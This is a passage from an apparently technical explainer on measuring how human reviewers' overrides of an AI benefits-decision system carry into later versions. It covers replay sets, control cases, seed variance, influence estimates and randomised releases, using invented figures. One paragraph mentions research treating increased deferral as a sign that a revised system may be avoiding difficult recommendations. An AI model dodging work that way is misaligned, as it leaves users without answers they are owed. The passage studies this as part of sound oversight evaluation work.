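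Testers have to define which claims count as the same class before they see the results. Otherwise they can look at which claims changed and define the class to fit. Too broad a class, such as everyone with irregular income, hides a real change among claims the override was never meant to affect, while too narrow a class contains little more than copies of the overridden claim. The reviewer's reason for the override is the best guide, if the log contains it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work shared between people and software agents, has reviewers tag each override with a reason, and lets an organisation search its overrides by tag, policy clause and model version. It also has reviewers mark edits that keep the decision and only improve the system's explanation, which don't belong in a replay set used to count changed decisions.

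Cases that look alike may have different causes. *RELAY* (2026) tried to get old versions of software to build again, and sorted 4,513 failures into 1,106 groups by their initial diagnosis. Fixing the first fault sometimes revealed a different one, so *RELAY* treated each group only as a suggestion and tested whether a repair that worked on one member worked on the others. Another 727 cases were the only ones in their group. An override log will probably also contain one-off claims, for which the agency will have no similar claims to test.

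The agency can also make neighbours by altering a single fact in a real claim, such as whether a seasonal worker has found a winter job. Liu and colleagues took 36 requests for advice that depended on a particular resource and wrote three versions of each, in which the player had the resource, lacked it, or might or might not have it. They compared giving the coach strategies in ordinary prose with giving it the same strategies plus explicit conditions for when each applies. On the logged requests the two were almost equal, with 82.5% and 82.0% of replies correct. When the resource was missing or unknown, the coach ignored that fact in 18.1% of replies with the prose and 10.4% with the explicit conditions. The sample was small enough that chance could explain the gap (p = 0.062). Still, the comparison shows how two versions of a system could score about the same on recorded cases but differ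 on slightly altered ones.

*Control cases* are unrelated to any override. A retired teacher's claim shouldn't change because reviewers reversed decisions on fruit pickers, so if many such claims change, something else in the update is responsible. A separate group of claims just outside the case class, such as those of self-employed people with uneven income, is also useful because a correction can affect them too. One of the revisions that Liu and colleagues tested improved correctness by 25.0 percentage points on the requests it was meant for and reduced it by 20.8 points on other requests it could affect. If the two groups were equally large, overall correctness would have risen by about 2 points.

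### The measures

For a replay set of n cases, let xᵢ be a stored case and hᵢ the reviewer's decision on it. P₀ is the old version and P₁ the new one, as before, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The *reversal rate* is

R(P₁) = (1/n) Σ 1[P₁(xᵢ) = hᵢ]

For the agency this is 120/400 = 30%. If the output varies between runs, each case contributes the share of its runs that match the reviewer.

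Neighbour cases usually have no reviewer's decision to match, so the measure uses the direction of the overrides instead. If reviewers turned refusals into payments, the change on neighbour cases is

N = (share that P₁ pays) − (share that P₀ pays)

The change on control cases, C, uses the same formula on the control claims. A positive N means that more seasonal workers get paid. This is evidence that decisions have changed, but not that they have improved, since some of those workers may not qualify.

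Both are net figures, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026), a system for drawing inferences from contracts reconsidered its first answers, and its accuracy barely moved, from 80.25% to 80.12%. It had corrected 20.9% of the wrong answers and made 5.3% of the right ones wrong. Because right answers were about four times as common, the two effects nearly cancelled out, which the paper calls "repair churn". The agency should therefore also report the share of neighbour and control claims whose decision changed in either direction.

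*Delay* is the time from an override to the deployment of the first version that gives the reviewer's decision on that case. In the example, 280 of the 400 claims have no delay yet because no version has reversed them. An average over the other 120 would make the agency look quicker than it is, so the share of all claims reversed within a set time, such as "30% within 90 days", is less misleading.

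*Persistence* is the share of reversed cases that a later version P₂ still decides the reviewer's way:

persistence = (cases reversed by both P₁ and P₂) / (cases reversed by P₁)

If P₂ keeps 90 of the 120, persistence is 75%. The other 30 may have been lost because a later update erased a correction, for example when a team rebuilt the model from an archive without the log. P₁'s decisions may also have matched the reviewer's on those 30 by chance.

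The *repeat-override rate* comes from live work instead of replay. It is the share of later reviewed cases of the same class that reviewers override in the same direction as the original override. If reviewers reversed 30 of 50 seasonal refusals before the update and 28 of 50 after it, they are still making the same correction. The measure takes little extra work and directly captures the burden on staff, but as an override rate for a single class, it has the general faults of override rates.

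A repeated override isn't always a failure either, because some corrections are meant for one case only. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a way of turning a programmer's correction of a coding agent into a lasting rule. Its tests include 192 corrections that the researchers labelled in advance with how long each should last and how widely it should apply. They meant 120 to be permanent, and the method made none of the other 72 permanent. If a reviewer at the agency pays a claim as a special exception, the system should still recommend refusing the next similar claim, and such overrides should not count against it.

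### When the system learns to ask

A system can respond to an override by deferring more cases of that kind to a reviewer. The replay set is poorly suited to detecting this, because every overridden claim at the agency had already been deferred. It can show the opposite change, in which the new version refuses one of those claims without sending it to a reviewer. The reversal rate would count that claim as unchanged, although the claimant is now worse off. The agency should therefore separately count the replayed claims that the new version would still send to a reviewer.

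The table sorts 500 neighbour claims and 500 control claims by what each version would do with them. The new version defers more often on the neighbour claims, most of which the old version decided alone.

| Claims (invented) | Pays | Refuses | Defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, old version | 150 | 325 | 25 |
| Neighbours, new version | 165 | 235 | 100 |
| Controls, old version | 300 | 175 | 25 |
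| Controls, new version | 303 | 170 | 27 |

Payments to seasonal workers rise by only 3 percentage points, from 30% to 33%, but deferrals rise by 15 points, from 5% to 20%, and 90 fewer people get an automatic refusal. A tester who looked only at payments would miss most of the change.

Liu and colleagues treat more deferral as a warning sign, since a revised system may just be avoiding difficult recommendations. Their release checks reject any revision that lowers the share of requests their game coach answers by more than three percentage points. That makes sense when players come for advice, but an agency might reasonably prefer that a person decide the claims its system gets wrong. Control cases help to distinguish this kind of deferral from general avoidance. Here deferral hardly rises among them, which suggests that the system has become cautious about seasonal workers and not about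 everyone. The control cases don't show whether reviewers can handle the extra claims.

### Tests for edited language models

Researchers who edit language models have already developed similar tests. Knowledge editing changes a particular fact that a model has learned, such as who holds an office, without retraining the whole model. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists the field's three original measures: whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still does when the question is reworded, and whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

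*ROSE* (2026) gives current formulas for them. If f is the model before the edit, f′ the model after it and o* the new answer, then

reliability = average of 1[f′(x) = o*] over the edited questions

generality = the same average over reworded versions of those questions

locality = average of 1[f′(x) = f(x)] over unrelated questions

*SAKE* (2025), which edits models that process sound, also measures "portability", the effect on related knowledge that should change because of the edit. *SCAN* (2026) adds a check on the model's general ability. The table gives the nearest equivalents of these measures for an override log.

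| Test of an edited model | Nearest measure for overrides |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Reversal rate |
| Generality | Change on neighbour cases that are almost copies |
| Portability | Change on other neighbour cases |
| Locality | Change on control cases |
| General ability | Accuracy over all cases |

Results from model editing show why the reversal rate is not enough by itself. *KLOD* (2026) had an edited model write its answers freely, as it would in use, and compared them with the intended ones. The usual test is easier because the tester supplies the earlier words of the correct answer while the model predicts the next. At one setting of the method, the model gave the new answer to 99.6% of the edited questions but only 48.0% of the reworded ones. A stronger setting raised the figure for reworded questions to 61.6% and left the figure for edited questions unchanged, but the model's general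 capability score fell from 60.77 to 57.65. An agency that pushes its system harder to generalise from overrides may face a similar trade-off, and the replay set alone wouldn't show it.

A broad test of ability can also miss damage. Researchers had often checked for side effects with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many subjects. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) found that even the editing method that did worst on MMLU questions lost only 1.17% compared with the unedited model. The paper's own questions, written to detect side effects, separated the methods much more clearly. For the agency, this is a reason to test claims just outside the case class rather than rely on its overall accuracy over 40,000 claims.

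Measuring the effect of overrides differs from measuring the effect of model edits in three ways. An editor knows what answer the model should give, whereas a reviewer may have been wrong, and how a system should treat mistaken overrides is a question of selectivity. SAKE and KLOD both point out that locality measures agreement with the old model, not correctness. If better earnings data lets the agency's system correct an old mistake about a retired teacher, a locality test would count the correction as harm. Finally, the edit is the only change in an editing experiment, so comparing results before and after gives its effect, whereas an agency's update usually changes several things at once.

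Before KLOD's edits, the model gave the intended answer to none of the edited questions and 0.2% of the reworded ones, so almost all of the later success must come from the edits. The same isn't true of a benefits claim, where the system could reach the intended decision by chance, because there are only two possible decisions and the old version was often unsure.

### Why 30% is too high

The old version scores zero on the replay set because the agency chose only claims on which the system and a reviewer disagreed. Some of these disagreements reflect a consistent tendency in the system. Others were close calls that happened to go against the reviewer, and a model retrained from a different random start, or on slightly different data, may decide those the other way. The new version will therefore tend to agree with the reviewers more often even if the developers made no use of the log. Statisticians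 call this *regression to the mean*. When cases are selected for an extreme result, the next result on the same cases is usually less extreme.

Suppose that 160 of the 400 claims were close calls, on which any retrained version has an even chance of recommending payment, and that every version would refuse the other 240. If qᵢ is the chance that a version retrained without the overrides agrees with the reviewer on claim i, the expected reversal rate is the average of the qᵢ:

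(160 × 0.5 + 240 × 0) / 400 = 20%

80 of the 120 reversals could have happened without any overrides. Suppose there were another 160 close calls on which the old version happened to recommend payment and the reviewer agreed. The retrained version would refuse about 80 of those. Over all 320 close calls, the system would recommend payment about as often as before. But the replay set contains only the 160 that the old version refused, so the agency sees the 80 changes from refusal to payment and none of the 80 changes from payment to refusal.

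Retraining can correct some of a model's earlier errors by chance. For each of three models, *Beat the AI* (2020) had people write reading-comprehension questions and kept only those the model answered wrongly, so each model scored 0% on its own set. The researchers then retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. Averaged over ten retrainings, the models answered 10.7%, 15.7% and 19.7% of the questions correctly. A benefits system that chooses between two decisions, rather than among all the phrases in a passage, could well gain more than this by chance.

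The same paper shows that a real effect can be much larger than the one produced by chance. When the researchers trained the BERT model on 10,000 ordinary questions, it answered 15.6% of a test set of questions that an earlier copy had failed to answer. When they trained it on 10,000 questions of that difficult kind instead, it answered 37.4%. Neither score alone would have shown how much the choice of training questions mattered.

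In Liu and colleagues' replays, 38.4% of the replies that had previously failed passed when the unchanged coach was run again. Its overall correctness changed by only 0.6 points, presumably because about as many good replies had turned bad. The researchers then wrote six small revisions and inserted them one at a time. These recovered about 40% of the failures, which would have looked like success without the rerun, but produced no real gain in correctness. Of the 15 groups of changes that the engineers had released to players, 13 showed no gain beyond this kind of variation. The researchers attributed the 38.4% to randomness in the coach's writing, but some of it probably came from the scoring, because the same language model that wrote the replies also scored them. When the model marked a reply as wrong, experts agreed only 55.6% of the time, and a good reply marked wrong by mistake can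 pass when it is scored again.

Apparent recovery also occurs when no model writes the output. In RELAY's attempts to restore old software, 286 of 2,451 failed builds (11.7%) later succeeded without any repair, and the researchers could not determine why. A fixed rule applied to stored data is least prone to this effect, because it gives the same answer every time it runs on the same claim. If the agency's developers change one hand-written rule and nothing else, a reversal on the replay set comes from that change, although they may have made it for reasons unrelated to the log.

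A replay set also gives a biased comparison between different systems. The agency might use its 400 claims to choose between its own retrained model and another company's product. The set contains the old model's mistakes and none of the other product's, so the other product has an advantage. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) showed this with language models by using one model at a time to filter out the easier test questions. The models' ranking depended on which model did the filtering, and the test could be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as that one.

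Neighbour cases largely avoid the problem, because nobody picked them for the old version's errors, so chance changes in either direction should roughly cancel out. This makes the 15-point rise in deferrals among the agency's seasonal workers better evidence of change than the 30% reversal rate, but it doesn't show that the overrides caused the change. Showing that requires measuring attributable uptake, which compares the new version with one that the agency updated in the same way but without the overrides.

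## How can an experiment show that the overrides caused the change?

The benefits agency's new version matches the reviewer's decision on 120 of the 400 replayed claims, but some of those reversals would have happened without the override log. To find out how many, the agency can run the same update again without the overrides. If that is impractical, for instance because developers make the changes by hand, the agency can randomly choose which kinds of override to include in the update first. The agency's figures are again invented.

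### Running the update twice

*Attributable uptake* is the reversal rate of a version updated with the overrides minus that of a version updated identically without them:

A = R(P₁) − R(Q₁)

Suppose Q₁, the version without the log, matches the reviewer's decision on 88 of the 400 claims, or 22%. Attributable uptake is then 30 − 22 = 8 percentage points. Close calls and other changes in the update account for the remaining 22 points.

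| | Q₁ agrees with the reviewer | Q₁ disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ agrees with the reviewer | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| P₁ disagrees | 28 | 252 | 280 |
| Total | 88 | 312 | 400 |

On 312 claims (60 + 252) the two versions decide alike, so the difference between them comes entirely from the 60 claims that only P₁ reversed and the 28 that only Q₁ reversed. If the overrides had no effect, a disagreement should be as likely to go one way as the other. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how lopsided the split is:

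(60 − 28)² / (60 + 28) = 11.6

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance 5% of the time, and a value of at least 11.6 less than once in a thousand. The standard error of the 8 points is √(60 + 28 − 32²/400) / 400, or about 2.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 12.5 points. Pairing narrows the interval, which would run from about 2 to 14 points if the agency had tested each version on a separate sample of 400 claims.

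The two updates have to match in everything except the log. Both need the same code, the same new earnings data and the same number of training steps. If the agency sets its payment threshold after training, it has to do the same for Q₁, using data that excludes the overrides.

Unlike Q₁, P₁ was trained on the 400 claims, so some of the 8 points may come from memorised answers. The agency can hold back a random half of the overrides from training and replay only those, or apply the same subtraction to neighbour cases. For example, deferrals among the 500 neighbour claims rose from 5% in the old version to 20% in the new one. If Q₁ defers 7% of them, the overrides account for 13 of those 15 points.

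If the update is a script, it is easy to rerun without the overrides. If developers make the update by meeting to read the log and rewrite a rule, the same people can't do it again as though they hadn't read the log. The agency could give a second team everything except the overrides, but the two teams would also differ in skill and judgement.

### Why one pair of runs is not enough

McNemar's test compares only the two versions the agency built, not the range of versions each update could have produced. A starting number called the *seed* determines the random choices in training, so two versions trained without the log would still disagree on some claims if their seeds differed.

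This matters mainly if one seed can move many claims together, because McNemar's test already allows for claims that flip independently. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, investigated this by training image classifiers 60,000 times at each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. After long training, 36.2% of the classifiers got one image right, 60.7% got another right, and 21.8% got both right, close to the 22.0% expected if the two results were independent.

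If errors are independent and case i goes wrong in a share εᵢ of runs, the accuracy over n cases should vary between runs with a standard deviation of

√( Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ) / n

After long training, the formula predicted noise of 0.145 points and Jordan observed 0.149. For training runs one-sixteenth as long, it predicted 0.22 points and he observed 0.56, so a test that assumed independence would have understated the noise by a factor of about 2.5. Jordan also found extra variation between runs when training was unstable and when the test cases came from a different distribution than the training data. The agency's replay set consists of claims that were hard for the system and on which a reviewer reversed its decision, so the agency shouldn't assume independence.

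Such a shift could happen if, for example, one run produces a system that gives slightly less weight to last summer's wages and so approves payment for many seasonal workers at once. The agency can check for this by repeating both updates with several random seeds and replaying the 400 claims each time.

| Reversal rate (invented) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
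| With the overrides | 30% | 23% | 35% | 28% | 34% | 30% |
| Without the overrides | 22% | 27% | 16% | 25% | 20% | 22% |

From run 2 alone, the agency would have concluded that the overrides made the system agree with reviewers less often, and from run 3 alone it would have estimated an uptake of 19 points. If the 160 close calls flipped independently, the rates without the overrides should have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, but it is 4.3. The average difference is still 8 points, but its 95% interval is now about 1 to 15. This interval treats the 400 claims as fixed, so to generalise to other overrides, the agency would also have to allow for variation between samples of claims.

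Differences between seeds can be this large, at least when developers fine-tune language models (train an existing model further on new data). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variation from training was roughly twice the usual error margin, which was ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each of its models five times. In the most extreme case, a small model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed, a gap about as big as the agency's effect. But fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially above the base model's score in every case, so seed variation doesn't make large effects hard to find.

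Sharing one seed between the two updates may not solve the problem, because training can magnify tiny differences. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) found that changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, with everything else the same, produced models that varied about as much as models from different seeds. Adding 600 overrides is a far bigger change, and it may also alter the order in which the other records arrive. Jordan reproduced the result but found that it depended on the length of training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that small disturbances reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge early in training, and that the effect diminished rapidly later. A shared seed is therefore more likely to help with a short update to an existing model than with training from scratch,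 but the agency should still do several runs.

Repeated runs also help with questions about individual claims. The agency can't conclude that the overrides helped in all 60 claims that only P₁ reversed, since 28 claims went the other way. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) points out that two fine-tuned models can have the same accuracy but differ in many of their individual predictions. If the system paid a certain claimant in nine of ten runs with the overrides and only one of ten without them, the agency would have much better evidence that the overrides helped that person.

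The spread between runs can change too. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found training examples that drastically changed the distribution of a result across runs without necessarily changing its average. Contradictory overrides at the agency could conceivably leave the average reversal rate the same but make each new version harder to predict.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Ten runs of a small benefits model might take an afternoon, but ten runs of a large language model could cost more than the agency's entire project. Influence estimates are a cheaper approximation. They use the trained model to estimate how its output would have changed if some training records had been absent. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the classical method, which estimates the effect of giving one record very slightly more weight. In a common form, the effect of including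 record z on the model's score for claim x is approximately

−(1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training records, f(x) is the score and L(z) is the model's error on the record. ∇ shows how a quantity changes as the weights change, and H describes how sharply the average training error curves around the current weights. The formula estimates the direction in which the record moved the weights and how much that movement changed the claim's score. To estimate the effect of the whole log, the agency would add up the results for all 600 overrides. This assumes that each override has a separate effect, but 30 overrides of the same kind may together cause a change that none would cause alone.

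These estimates can also vary with the random seed used in training. *f-INE* (2025) found that three common methods (influence functions, TRAK and TracIn) gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed. It proposes defining influence through a hypothesis test that accounts for the randomness of training.

They can also go wrong by modelling the wrong training process. Some methods follow a model's training step by step but assume a simpler optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) than the one developers used. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) corrected this mismatch in four settings, from small networks to a language model with about a billion weights, and the correlation between estimated and true influence rose by 10% to over 300%. This is encouraging for developers who know exactly how they trained their model, but outside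 auditors often don't have that information.

Researchers usually check influence estimates by training models on many random subsets of the data and testing whether the estimates predict the results. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* that seed variation also distorts this check. They calculate a ratio, λ, by dividing the variance between seeds by the variance between subsets. Its median was 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.19 for a model that judges whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for a small language model. The seed therefore affected the image classifier's results much more than the choice of subset did.

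If the checkers average R runs for each subset, the correlation they observe is

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

With λ = 3.43, even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 against single runs and 0.77 against averages of five runs. A low score may therefore reflect noise in the retrained models rather than a fault in the estimates. Vary and colleagues use the differences between runs to measure the noise and correct for it, and need only two runs per subset. The agency can't rely on so few runs for its own comparison, because their method pools the noise over many subsets and the agency has only two datasets, one with the log and one without.

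For a model as small as the agency's, reruns are the better choice. Influence estimates are more useful for ranking thousands of overrides by their likely effect. The agency can then check the ranking by rerunning the update without the top-ranked overrides. Influence estimates only trace how training changed the weights, so they cannot detect an effect that went through a rule, a prompt or a developer's decision.

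### Choosing at random which corrections go first

Suppose the agency's developers read the overrides each quarter and decide what to change. The agency could sort the overrides into 60 case classes, such as seasonal workers, parents who share custody and people with two part-time jobs, and randomly assign 30 to the next update. Developers would receive the overrides from those 30 classes straight away and the rest the following quarter. After the update, the agency would compare the two groups' reversal rates on overridden claims that it had kept out of the update.

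Reviewers' decisions take effect immediately in both groups. If a reviewer overturns the refusal of a parent's claim, that parent gets paid whether the class goes first or waits. Only the system's learning from the decision is delayed.

The agency randomises whole classes because the system can apply what it learns from one override to other cases in the same class. If the agency put half the seasonal workers' overrides into the update and held back the other half, decisions in both halves could improve together, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that the overrides had no effect. When a system learns separately about each user, an experiment can randomise individual users instead, as Mozilla's study of YouTube's feedback controls did.

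Using one version for both groups also removes some of the noise found in reruns. If the new version happens to be more generous to everyone, both groups' rates rise and the difference between them stays the same. This doesn't remove noise that affects some classes more than others. To account for that noise, the agency can shuffle the labels "first" and "waiting" among the classes thousands of times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the one it observed.

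Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments in a single training run of a language model by inserting the data for all ten. One experiment added invented facts to see whether the model would learn them, and another added answers to test questions to see how much they inflated its scores. Together, the ten experiments changed 1.8% of the training data. Five of them repeated earlier studies that had used separate training runs, and reached the same broad conclusions as those studies. The agency's model learns to sort cases into categories using tables of data, and Bordt and Pawelczyk say it is unclear whether their method would work for either that task or that kind of data.

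### The cost of delaying a fix

The obvious objection is that the agency would knowingly leave some faults in place. Suppose each of the 30 waiting classes produces 50 claims a month, and the overrides would correct the decision on 4% of them. A three-month delay then causes 30 × 50 × 3 × 0.04 = 180 wrong decisions. Reviewers would catch some of these, but the system decides most claims without them.

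A staggered release answers part of the objection. Every class gets its turn, for example 20 classes each quarter for three quarters, and chance decides only the order. If the developers can handle only 20 classes a quarter anyway, the lottery adds no delay overall. It only replaces the order they would otherwise have used, which might have depended mostly on who complained the most. The agency also doesn't know beforehand whether an update will help. Some overrides are mistaken, and a change that goes wrong will affect fewer claimants if it starts with a third of the classes.

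That reply is weak where developers can tell which faults are serious. A fault that leaves people without rent money should be fixed first, and if a method has no legal basis, as with income averaging in Robodebt, the agency should stop using it everywhere at once. It can fix such classes immediately and randomise the rest, although the result will then apply only to less urgent corrections. It could also send reviewers more claims from the classes still waiting to be corrected, if it has enough staff and tests both groups on stored claims that the extra reviews don't affect.

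If a script performs the update, the agency doesn't need to delay any corrections. It can deploy a version trained on all the overrides and build separate test versions using the overrides from random halves of the classes. The test versions never handle live claims, and the agency can draw new halves as often as it likes. Delaying real corrections is easiest to justify where people make the changes by hand and can make them only once.

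In a staggered release, the agency has to compare classes at the same date, because reversal rates may drift over the year as the economy or the earnings data change. It should therefore compare the first 20 classes with the 40 still waiting, not with their own earlier results. After the last group enters, no waiting classes remain for comparison.

### When learning spills over

Randomising classes prevents most spillover within a class, but all the classes still share one model. Overrides about seasonal workers might lead the model to give less weight to last year's wages in general, which would also change decisions on self-employed people in the waiting group. Statisticians call it *interference* when the treatment of one unit affects the outcome of another.

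Suppose that without any overrides both groups would have a reversal rate of 22%. Overrides raise the rate to 30% in the classes that go first, and spillover raises it to 25% in the waiting classes. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 5 points, although the overrides raised the first group's rate by 8. Spillover can also inflate the result. If what the system learns from one class makes it worse at another, the waiting group's rate falls and the gap widens.

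Most of the research on this problem concerns A/B tests of recommendation systems, which randomly assign users to one of two algorithms. Those algorithms share their training data, whereas the agency's two groups supply different training data to a single model. But in both cases, what the system learns from one group changes how it treats the other.

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) gives the example of a video platform testing a new ranking formula that favours longer viewing. Users who get the new formula watch more long videos, and their viewing records go into the data that trains the prediction models for everyone. This changes the predictions that the old formula uses, so the old formula starts to behave differently too. The test then no longer compares what would happen if all users had the new formula with what would happen if all users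 had the old one.

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this on a large commercial system. An experiment had boosted recently published content in a random quarter of countries. Among the other countries, those whose users' tastes had previously been more similar to those of users in boosted countries also began to watch more of this content. This is a correlation across countries, and the paper notes that it isn't rigorous proof, but it is consistent with the effect having spread through the shared training data.

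This mistake can make an experiment favour the worse algorithm. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses algorithms that must choose between trying new options and repeating whatever has worked best so far. An algorithm that never experiments performs badly alone, because it can settle on a poor option and never discover a better one. When it shares data with an algorithm that does experiment, it can use that algorithm's discoveries without trying poor options itself, and so can perform better in the comparison. The paper proposes checking for this error during the gradual roll-outs that companies do anyway. If overall results get worse as more users move to the apparent winner, the comparison has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

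The agency could adapt the idea by building test versions that include the overrides from a quarter, half and then three-quarters of its classes. If the results for the classes left out change as that share grows, learning is spilling over to them. Or it could build a version with no overrides and run the waiting classes through it. In the example above, their result would be 22% in that version and 25% in the shared one, which accounts for the missing 3 points.

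### Separate models

The usual remedy is to give each arm of the experiment its own model and train it only on that arm's data. To do this, the agency would deploy both P₁ and Q₁ and assign live claims to them at random. P₁'s later updates would include reviewers' overrides of its recommendations, while Q₁ would continue to learn from everything except overrides. This experiment could also measure outcomes that replaying stored claims cannot, such as whether refused claimants appeal.

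Using separate models can reduce the average error but make the estimates vary more. In Si's simulation of the video platform, sharing the data overstated the change in the proportion of short videos by 0.018 on average, while separate models were off by 0.003. But the estimates from separate models varied about seven times as much from one simulated test to the next.

Si then ran tests in which both arms used the same formula, so any apparent effect was false. Standard statistics should have shown an effect in about 5% of these tests. When each arm had its own model, they showed one in 60% to 94%, depending on the outcome measured. The standard error accounted for differences between users but not for differences between two separately trained models. Relying on McNemar's test after one pair of runs is the same mistake, and adding users or claims doesn't correct it.

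Splitting the data also leaves each model with less to train on. Brennan and colleagues warn that this may reduce one algorithm's performance more than the other's, especially if the arms are of unequal size, which creates a new bias. This would be less of a problem for the agency at first, because both versions could train on the same 40,000 claims a month and differ only in the 600 overrides. But if each version later handled half the claims, P₁ would receive only about 300 overrides a month and might learn more slowly than in normal use.

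Some methods keep part of the shared data. Si trains an additional model to estimate which arm a record came from, then gives more weight, for each arm, to records that arm would probably have produced. In the simulation, this had about as little bias as separate models and much less variation, but it still raised false alarms in 9% to 45% of tests. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, instead discard records on which the two models would have acted too differently. They tested this on live advertising, first building a reference model from data that no other model had influenced. The reference model paid 19.58 per click in local currency, compared with 9.73 for the model trained on shared data, 10.74 for the one trained only on its own data, and 20.02 and 24.94 for two that used filtered data.

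On these figures, filtering helped but separating the data hardly did. However, the comparison covered only one advertiser for three days, and the 95% interval for the reference alone ran from 13.33 to 32.16. The comparison mainly shows how hard it is to measure such effects in live use.

It is less expensive to keep the shared model and choose classes that don't affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked whether their ten experiments affected one another by briefly training a partly trained model on the data for one experiment at a time and measuring the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant spillover. When they did the same with standard test questions, training on the answers to an easy science test raised the score on a harder one by 6.2 points. The agency could briefly train its model on one class's overrides at a time and merge any classes that affect each other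 before randomising.

### How many classes the experiment needs

An experiment with too few classes may miss an effect as large as the agency's 8 points. The smallest effect it can reliably detect depends on the number of classes and the number of test claims, or *probes*, in each. Claims from the same class tend to get the same decision, so a second seasonal worker's claim adds less information than a claim from an untested class. The *within-class correlation* ρ measures this similarity. At 0, claims in a class are no more alike than claims from different classes, and at 1, all claims in a class get the same decision.

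Let k be the number of classes in each group, m the number of probes per class and p the reversal rate without the overrides. The smallest difference that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, is about

δ = 2.8 × √( 2p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (km) )

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% test, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. The part in square brackets adjusts for testing similar claims. With ρ = 0.05 and 20 probes per class, it is 1.95, so the agency needs nearly twice as many claims as it would if they were unrelated. The table uses that correlation and the 22% rate from the rerun.

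| Classes in total | Probes per class | Probes in total | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 9.4 points |
| 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 8.1 points |
| 120 | 20 | 2,400 | 6.6 points |

The smallest design would probably miss an uptake of 8 points. Doubling the number of claims in each class would barely allow the agency to detect an uptake of that size, while spreading the same total over twice as many classes would allow it to detect one comfortably smaller. With 60 classes, the smallest detectable uptake would still be 6.7 points even with unlimited probes.

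These figures are slightly optimistic because the calculation treats results as equally variable in both groups. Results vary more at a reversal rate of 30% than at 22%, which adds 0.3 to 0.6 points to the smallest detectable difference. The correlation between claims within a class, ρ, has a larger effect. If ρ is 0.15, the smallest difference that the design with 60 classes of 20 can detect rises to about 13 points. The agency can estimate ρ in advance by replaying old claims through earlier versions of the system.

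If results vary between seeds as much as they did in the five runs above, the rerun design would need about seven updates with the overrides and seven without to have the same 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference on its fixed replay set. That takes computing time but no additional overrides. The class experiment uses 1,200 overrides as probes, which is two months' worth, and the agency can't also train on them.

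The agency can't just keep dividing its claims into smaller classes either. Separating fruit pickers from ski instructors adds a class, but what the system learns about one will almost certainly spill over to the other. Merging related classes reduces the spillover but makes the estimate less precise. With the same 1,200 probes and ρ still at 0.05, going from 60 classes to 40 raises the smallest detectable difference from 9.4 to 10.5 points.

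## What can be inferred when no experiment is possible?

The benefits agency can run an experiment only if it controls the update, or at least decides which corrections its developers receive first. An outside auditor usually can't do either. The agency may also be unable to if a supplier maintains the model, or if the update happened two years ago and nobody kept the old version. It will still have records of which claims the system deferred, who reviewed them, what the reviewers decided and when each version went live.

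Economists and epidemiologists have several methods for drawing causal conclusions from such records. They developed these methods for other questions, and some apply to uptake better than others. The agency's figures are still invented.

### Claims on either side of a cutoff

Suppose a university gives a scholarship to every student with at least 70 marks. Students with 69 and 70 marks are almost equally able, so if their later results differ sharply, the scholarship is the likely reason. This comparison is called a *regression discontinuity* design. It needs a score, known as the running variable, and a cutoff at which treatment changes. The key assumption is that without the scholarship, later results would rise smoothly with marks and not jump at 70.

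A deferring system has a cutoff of this kind, because a person decides the cases whose deferral score is above a threshold. Palomba and colleagues use that score as the running variable and accuracy as the outcome. They distinguish two scenarios. If the evaluator has the model's predictions on the deferred cases, the evaluator can compare the person with the model directly. If those predictions are missing, for example because a company won't disclose them to an auditor, the evaluator estimates the effect of deferring from the jump in accuracy at the threshold.

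The researchers tested this with seven deferring systems on five datasets: one synthetic set, photographs in ten categories, images of galaxies, online posts that might be hateful, and chest X-rays. They moved the threshold to vary the share of cases the model decided. In the first scenario, deferring usually helped, and it helped most when the system deferred selectively. For the most accurate system on the online posts, human decisions were 1.9 percentage points more accurate than the model's when a person decided everything, and 29.5 points more accurate when the system deferred only a tenth of the posts. On the X-rays, the gain reached 26.2 points for male patients, but for female patients it was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the galaxies, deferring reduced accuracy unless the model kept at least 70% of the cases, and even then it brought no clear gain.

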